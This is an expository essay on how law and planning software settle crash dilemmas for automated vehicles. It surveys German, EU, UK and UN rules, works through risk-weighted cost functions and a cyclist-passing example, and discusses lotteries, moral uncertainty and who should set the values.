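Manufacturers can't wait for moral philosophers to agree, because a vehicle will do something in every emergency. Lawmakers have answered some of the moral questions, mostly the easier ones. The engineers who write the planning software settle the rest, even if they don't intend to.

### Germany's ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people, among them lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure, 2017), contains 20 rules. Most concern ordinary matters such as licensing and data, but rules 8 and 9 deal with dilemmas.

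In rule 9 the commission strictly prohibits distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission also says that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission forbids offsetting but allows a program that reduces injuries. It explains this apparent contradiction by arguing that, before anyone knows who will be hurt, a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest. This resembles the argument about the six workers who draw lots. The commission compares such a program to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can name in advance.

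The condition is hard to meet. In the imaginary town where some residents ride far more than others, minimising deaths made frequent riders less safe, so the commission's argument wouldn't justify minimising deaths there.

The commission also refuses to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. It cites a 2006 judgement in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. But the commission's members could not agree about cases where several people are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many as possible. If a vehicle's brakes fail and it must hit either five people or one, it isn't obvious whether the prohibition or this unresolved exception applies.

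According to rule 8, nobody can clearly standardise a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, or program a response that is beyond ethical question. The reason is partly legal. A German driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court decides his culpability afterwards, knowing the circumstances, whereas a programmer would need a general answer beforehand.

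This accurately reflects the lack of agreement, but it gives an engineer nothing to implement. If nobody programs a response to dilemmas, the response will come from braking and steering software written for other purposes.

The commission is more helpful on liability. When an airbag goes off improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise such risks. The commission would treat collision-avoidance software the same way. That gives manufacturers a partial answer to Lin's talk of premeditated homicide, since a foreseeable death can be a wrong without making the programmer liable.

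### From advice to binding law

The German parliament later turned part of this advice into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) requires an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weight them by personal characteristics. A manufacturer therefore may not program a car to prefer a child to a pensioner. But section 1e leaves open whether the car should prefer five people to one, because parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims.

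The act sends one kind of hard choice to a human. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree, it must stop somewhere as safe as possible, suggest a manoeuvre, and send data to a "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone, so the supervisor can't order the vehicle to sacrifice somebody.

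The European Union has its own conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, available on EUR-Lex. As adopted in 2022, it also forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. In addition, the protection of people outside the vehicle must not be subordinate to that of people inside. This rules out the car that respondents in the American surveys most wanted to buy, which protects its passengers however many pedestrians die. It doesn't require the opposite, so a vehicle that gave everyone's life equal weight would comply. (The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended these rules, so manufacturers have to check the consolidated wording.)

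The 2022 regulation also contains a rare numerical target. A footnote suggests that one death per ten million hours of operation could be acceptable when manufacturers first bring such vehicles to market. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, or about a quarter of the American rate. European roads are safer than American ones, so the improvement over European drivers would be smaller. The figure is indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

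### Judging the whole drive

In 2020 a group of 14 experts advised the European Commission to treat dilemmas as part of a broader problem of distributing risk. Jean-François Bonnefon, who had also led the surveys on the social dilemma, chaired the group. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing each group's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road.

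Suppose cyclists account for 5% of those hours and 15% of the deaths, while car occupants account for 80% of the hours and 60% of the deaths. The ratio is 3 for cyclists and 0.75 for car occupants. Policymakers could then require automated vehicles to slow down near cyclists or give them more room, as long as the total harm to other groups doesn't rise above its present level. The experts see this as correcting an inequality that results partly from how humans drive now, not as valuing a cyclist's safety more highly.

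A vehicle's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the vehicle followed these principles throughout the events leading to the crash and could not reasonably have prevented the dilemma by acting earlier. For example, a faultless decision in the last half-second doesn't excuse a car that was going too fast past a school.

This approach fits recorded crashes better than a list of whom to hit, and it doesn't require engineers to foresee every dilemma. The moral question then becomes how to distribute risk, which the recommendations settle only in part. They require that no group be worse off than under conventional driving, but many distributions would meet that requirement.

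### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". The secretary must first prepare a statement of principles for judging safety, which must aim for a level of safety equal to, or higher than, that of "careful and competent human drivers".

This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But it is hard to check against crash records, since there are no reliable mileage figures for sober drivers.

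In June 2026 the government published a draft of the principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It chose a safety standard "equal to" that of competent and careful drivers over one "higher than" it, arguing that nobody has defined a higher standard and that requiring one would delay vehicles that could save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had found the standard too low. In an older consultation, 56% supported a competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

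The draft contains ten principles about behaviour and no numerical target. The department reasons that British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful crash rates, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Showing that a fleet causes fewer deaths presents the same difficulty, because it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Testing behaviour is quicker, but a vehicle could behave carefully in every test and still have an unfamiliar fault.

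Under the principles, vehicles should interact safely with emergency services, which stalled Waymos failed to do in San Francisco. Vehicles should also behave predictably, which is about as close as any of these texts comes to requiring consistency. But predictability here means that other road users can understand what the vehicle is about to do, not that the manufacturer has published a rule for choosing between victims. The department left explainability out of the principles, preferring to deal with it elsewhere in the regulations.

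Under the draft, vehicles facing a dilemma should minimise potential harm and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. The draft doesn't mention choosing between one life and several.

According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was open until 9 September 2026, and the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses have to approve it before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle under the act.

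### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain backed them (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

The rules in Regulation 185 aren't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of those countries object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A guidance document on how to apply the rules went to the forum's November session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

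According to the British department, the draft requires vehicles to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles on the road. A standard like this sets how safe a company's vehicles must be overall, but it can't by itself determine whom they should protect, because competent and careful people disagree about Millar's tunnel problem.

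The table compares the European and British texts on four questions.

| Question | German commission | German Road Traffic Act | EU regulation (2022 text) | UK draft principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People or property? | People | People | People | Not addressed |
| May personal traits count? | No | No | No | Not addressed |
| Five people or one? | No offsetting, but reducing injuries in general may be justifiable | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
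| Passengers or people outside? | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice others | Not addressed | People outside not subordinate | No disproportionate rise in risk for any group |

The rules are clearest where the public already mostly agrees. For example, few people would want a car to hit a pedestrian to avoid damaging a lamp post. The original trolley problem is the least settled question.

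### How a vehicle chooses a path

Whatever the law leaves open, the planning software has to produce a path. A typical planner works in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds by varying the steering and speed, and discards any the vehicle can't physically follow.
2. It predicts where other road users might go and how likely each possibility is.
3. For each path, it estimates every person's probability of being in a collision and how badly the collision would hurt them, using factors such as the speed and angle of impact.
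4. It gives each path a cost, follows the cheapest, and repeats the process a moment later with new sensor data.

The risk to person $i$ on path $u$ is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause:

$$R_i(u) = p_i(u)\,H_i(u)$$

This resembles Goodall's scoring formula but keeps a separate figure for each person, so the planner can account for who bears the risk as well as how much there is.

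Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) built such a planner at the Technical University of Munich and described it in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. They designed it with the European expert group's recommendations in mind. It combines five principles: minimising overall risk, prioritising the worst-off person, treating people equally, taking account of responsibility, and keeping risks below an acceptable maximum.

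In simplified form, three of these principles can become terms in a cost function:

$$J(u) = w_1\sum_i R_i(u) + w_2\max_i R_i(u) + w_3\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i(u)-R_j(u)\rvert$$

The first term adds up everyone's risk, the second is the risk to whoever is worst off, and the third measures how unequal the risks are. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each term counts. The formula can account for responsibility by discounting the risk to someone who caused the danger, for instance by running a red light. The acceptable maximum is a limit on each person's risk, and a path that exceeds it is ruled out if a safer one exists.

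The Munich team tried the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Simulations can show how risk moves from one person to another when engineers change the weights, but not which weights are right. The results also depend on accurate estimates of $p$ and $H$, which are hard to check against real crashes because serious crashes are rare.

### Two paths and three people

Suppose an automated vehicle is passing a cyclist while a car comes the other way. Path A keeps close to the cyclist, and path B moves towards the oncoming car. In the table, harm runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is death, and risks are in units of 1 in 10,000. The numbers are invented, and the risks are much higher than in ordinary driving.

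| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1% × 0.8 = 80 | 0.5% × 0.8 = 40 |
| Passenger | 0.5% × 0.1 = 5 | 1.5% × 0.2 = 30 |
| Oncoming driver | 0.5% × 0.1 = 5 | 1.5% × 0.2 = 30 |
| Total risk | 90 | 100 |
| Highest individual risk | 80 | 40 |

A planner that minimises total risk takes path A, while one that protects the person at greatest risk takes path B, which halves the cyclist's risk but increases total risk by a ninth.

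If the planner combines the two with $w_1 = 1$, $w_3 = 0$ and $w_2 = w$, path A's total is $90 + 80w$ and path B's is $100 + 40w$. The vehicle takes the path with the lower total, so it chooses path B whenever $w$ is above 0.25. At 0.2 it stays close to the cyclist, and at 0.3 it moves away. An engineer cannot determine which of those weights to use from facts about the road.

The equality term also favours path B, because the differences between people's risks add up to 150 on path A and only 20 on path B. But minimising these differences alone can lead to a bad choice. If a path C exposed all three people to a risk of 80, the differences would be zero and a planner using only the equality term would choose it. Yet compared with path A, path C puts two people at much greater risk and helps nobody. This is a good reason to keep $w_3$ small or to use the equality term only alongside the others.

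The laws don't determine the choice between A and B, because neither path depends on anyone's age or gender, and neither favors the passenger over people outside. The European experts would accept path B as a way to protect cyclists if the oncoming driver's risk of 30 were no higher than the risk conventional driving already imposes on drivers. If it were higher, their recommendation would count against path B, even though the cyclist would still be in the most danger.

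### Fragile people and forbidden traits

The harm estimate $H$ raises a legal problem. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die in the same collision. If the software accounts for this and can recognise age, the older person's $H$ goes up, and the vehicle will tend to steer the danger towards the younger one. Age then affects who bears the risk, even though nobody has decided that old people's lives are worth more.

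When danger to human life is unavoidable, German and EU law forbid giving people different weight based on personal characteristics. But the EU regulation also requires a vehicle's collision-avoidance strategy to account for road users' vulnerability. Under Britain's draft, vehicles should show consideration around children, older adults and disabled people. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest giving more space to young children and wheelchair users.

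These demands are compatible if a vehicle slows down for a child in good time, and ignores the child's age once it can no longer avoid endangering somebody. But a planner may have no clear point at which one situation becomes the other, and the experts concede that this moment may be hard to pinpoint. The German provision applies to endangering lives as well as ending them, so a lawyer could argue that it also covers the choice between path A and path B.

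One cautious solution is to let $H$ depend on whether someone is walking, cycling or inside a car, but not on their age. Age could still affect how the vehicle predicts movement, since a small child is more likely to run into the road. The vehicle would then be more careful around children because they are unpredictable, not because it ranks their lives higher. None of these texts makes exactly this distinction.

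### Fixed rules

Somebody still has to choose $w$, or decide in some other way what happens when moral opinion is divided. The simplest way is to adopt a fixed rule, such as "brake and stay in lane" or "always use $w = 0.3$". A vehicle can apply such a rule in a fraction of a second, regulators can test it, and other road users can learn what to expect.

A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong. The German commission admits this about its rule 7, which puts people before property. Hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and other property damage might cut off a city's electricity and hurt far more people than the vehicle spared. The commission adopted the rule anyway because it is technically feasible now and would do the most to reduce accidents in most cases. That defence seems reasonable where exceptions are rare and hard to detect, but it is weaker for a rule such as waiting at dark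 traffic signals, where the exceptions can all occur on the same evening.

### Random choice

If a vehicle must hit one of two people and has no good reason to prefer either, a random choice gives each the same chance of survival. It also can't discriminate, as long as the software doesn't use information about who they are. Generating a random number takes almost no time.

The case for it weakens when the numbers differ, because tossing a coin between five people and one costs more lives than always sparing the five. A compromise is a lottery that spares the five with a probability of 5/6. The average is then

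$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 5 \approx 1.67$$

deaths. The single person has some chance of survival, at a price of two extra deaths in every three such crashes. Someone who thinks that fairness requires giving her a chance may accept that price, but the five can reply that most of them would prefer a rule under which they all live.

The vehicle would also have to draw the lot once and keep to the result. If it tossed a new coin each time it replanned, ten times a second, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of choosing the same side throughout one second. Otherwise it would switch sides partway through, which could be worse than either choice. Investigators would need a record of the draw to distinguish a fair lottery from a fault.

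Randomness is more defensible as a tie-breaker. It treats people equally when there is no other reason to favor one over another, but it doesn't help to decide whether such a reason exists.

### Weighting moral theories

Someone who is unsure whether consequentialism or deontology is right could let both influence the decision, in proportion to how likely she thinks each is to be true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) develop this idea in *Moral Uncertainty*. The expected choiceworthiness of an option $A$ is

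$$EC(A) = \sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(A)$$

Here $C(T_i)$ is her credence in theory $T_i$, or how probable she thinks it is, and $CW_i(A)$ is how strongly that theory favours option $A$. She should pick the option with the highest total.

Take the switch case, and suppose she gives 60% credence to a theory that counts deaths and 40% to one that forbids killing. Let doing nothing score 0 on both. Turning the trolley saves four lives on balance, so it scores +4 on the first theory. On the theory that forbids killing, it scores $-k$, which stands for how wrong the killing is. Then

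$$EC(\text{turn}) = 0.6\times 4 - 0.4k = 2.4 - 0.4k$$

She should turn the trolley if $k$ is below 6 and leave it alone if $k$ is above 6, but neither theory determines $k$. A deontologist can say that killing is worse than lying, and perhaps how much worse, but has no reason to measure the wrong of killing in the consequentialist's units of lives saved. Multiplying every score in the deontological theory by ten wouldn't change anything that theory recommends, but it could reverse her decision.

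One proposal is to rescale each moral theory's scores so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. If someone is 60% confident in a theory that favors turning the trolley and 40% confident in one that favors doing nothing, turning it scores 0.6 and doing nothing scores 0.4. With only two options, this method always follows whichever theory the person finds more likely. It also gives a theory on which the choice hardly matters as much influence as an equally likely theory on which the wrong choice is a catastrophe.

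Without such a limit, an improbable theory can dominate the decision. Suppose she has 1% credence in the theory that forbids killing, and killing scores −1,000 under it. That theory contributes −10, which outweighs the +3.96 from the theory she is 99% sure of. An absolute prohibition is even harder to include because no finite score can express it.

A computer could do the arithmetic in far less than a second, but choosing the credences and the common scale is difficult, and nobody can do it during a skid. The method therefore suits designers and regulators with months to choose a planner's weights. Even for them, its main use may be to show which assumptions matter. An engineer who learns that the verdict changes at $k = 6$ knows that the disagreement is about whether $k$ is above or below 6, though she still doesn't know which side is right.

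### Referring hard choices to people

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that some choices remain hard even with more information or better calculation, and that AI systems should recognise these choices and involve people in them.

A committee choosing which of two patients should get a kidney may conclude that neither has the stronger claim. If the claims were exactly equal, a small change, such as one extra month of life for patient A, should settle the matter in A's favour, but often it wouldn't seem to. Chang explains this by arguing that the two options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. In such a case the reasons don't settle the choice, and a person can commit herself to one option and take responsibility for it.

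A sceptic could say that the committee simply doesn't know which claim is stronger, which would also explain why one month doesn't settle it. The practical advice still partly holds, because there is reason for a system to request help when it can't determine which option is better, whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

An ordinary cost function can't represent parity, where two options are not equal but neither is better, because one of two unequal numbers is always lower. A designer could get closer by leaving options unranked when their costs are close. A hospital's system might refer any two patients whose scores are within 10% of each other to a committee. People's answers are also least stable in these cases, so the committee should deliberate and give reasons rather than supply one quick answer for the software to copy.

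In a road emergency, there is no time to ask a person what to do. A car at 30 mph travels 44 feet in a second. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to react when the automation failed suddenly before a curve, and none kept the car on the road. They conclude that a vehicle should never hand over control so abruptly.

Referring a decision to a person works better when the vehicle can stop first, as in the German arrangement for a blocked lane. But waiting can still cause harm. During the power cut in San Francisco, hundreds of stopped vehicles needed answers from the same few people, and some of the vehicles blocked an ambulance while they waited.

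Of these methods, only fixed rules and random tie-breaking need little preparation before a vehicle can use them in an emergency. Weighting theories and consulting people take longer, but both can happen before the vehicle leaves the factory. A committee could spend a year deciding whether $w$ should be 0.2 or 0.3, and the planner could then apply that value in milliseconds. On the road, this would look like a fixed rule, but one with a better justification.

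### Whose values go into the machine

Such a committee would still have to answer people who reasonably disagree with it. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov argue that the leading ways of giving AI systems values don't solve this problem. They examine three:

- **Crowdsourcing** collects many people's moral judgements and combines them, as in the voting system built from Moral Machine data.
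- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** trains a model to produce answers that human raters prefer.
- **Constitutional AI** trains a model to follow a written list of principles.

Schuster and Kilov look for two kinds of reason to accept a controversial decision from such a system. An epistemic reason is evidence that the decision is likely to be correct, like a doctor's record of accurate diagnoses. A political reason concerns who had the authority to decide, and can apply even to people who think the decision is wrong. Someone who opposed a speed limit may still have reason to obey it, because a legislature she helped elect passed it by a fair procedure.

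They find that none of the three approaches provides either. Website visitors and paid raters aren't moral experts, and nobody authorised them to decide for everyone else. A company may write its model's constitution thoughtfully, but someone who rejects the constitution's principles had no vote on them and has no particular reason to defer to the company.

The argument is stronger on political authority than on expertise. If many people judge independently and are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, their majority is more reliable than any one of them, so a survey could in theory provide some evidence about what is right. But people's judgements aren't independent if they share the same biases, and a majority that depends on the order or wording of the questions is poor evidence. The voting system's designers could also reply that the vehicle would use the votes only where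 no law settles the question. A legislature might authorise this, but the authority would then come from the legislature, not the votes.

The same objection applies to a planner's weights. Britain's safety principles will have some political authority if both Houses approve them, even over people who wanted a higher standard. But the draft leaves the choice between path A and path B to whoever sets $w$, probably an employee of the manufacturer. The German commission's rule 12 suggests a partial remedy by calling for guidance on programming automated vehicles that is as transparent as possible, made public, and reviewed by a suitable independent body. A cyclist who thinks $w$ should be 0.3 could then at least find out that it is 0.2 and know whom to ask for a change.
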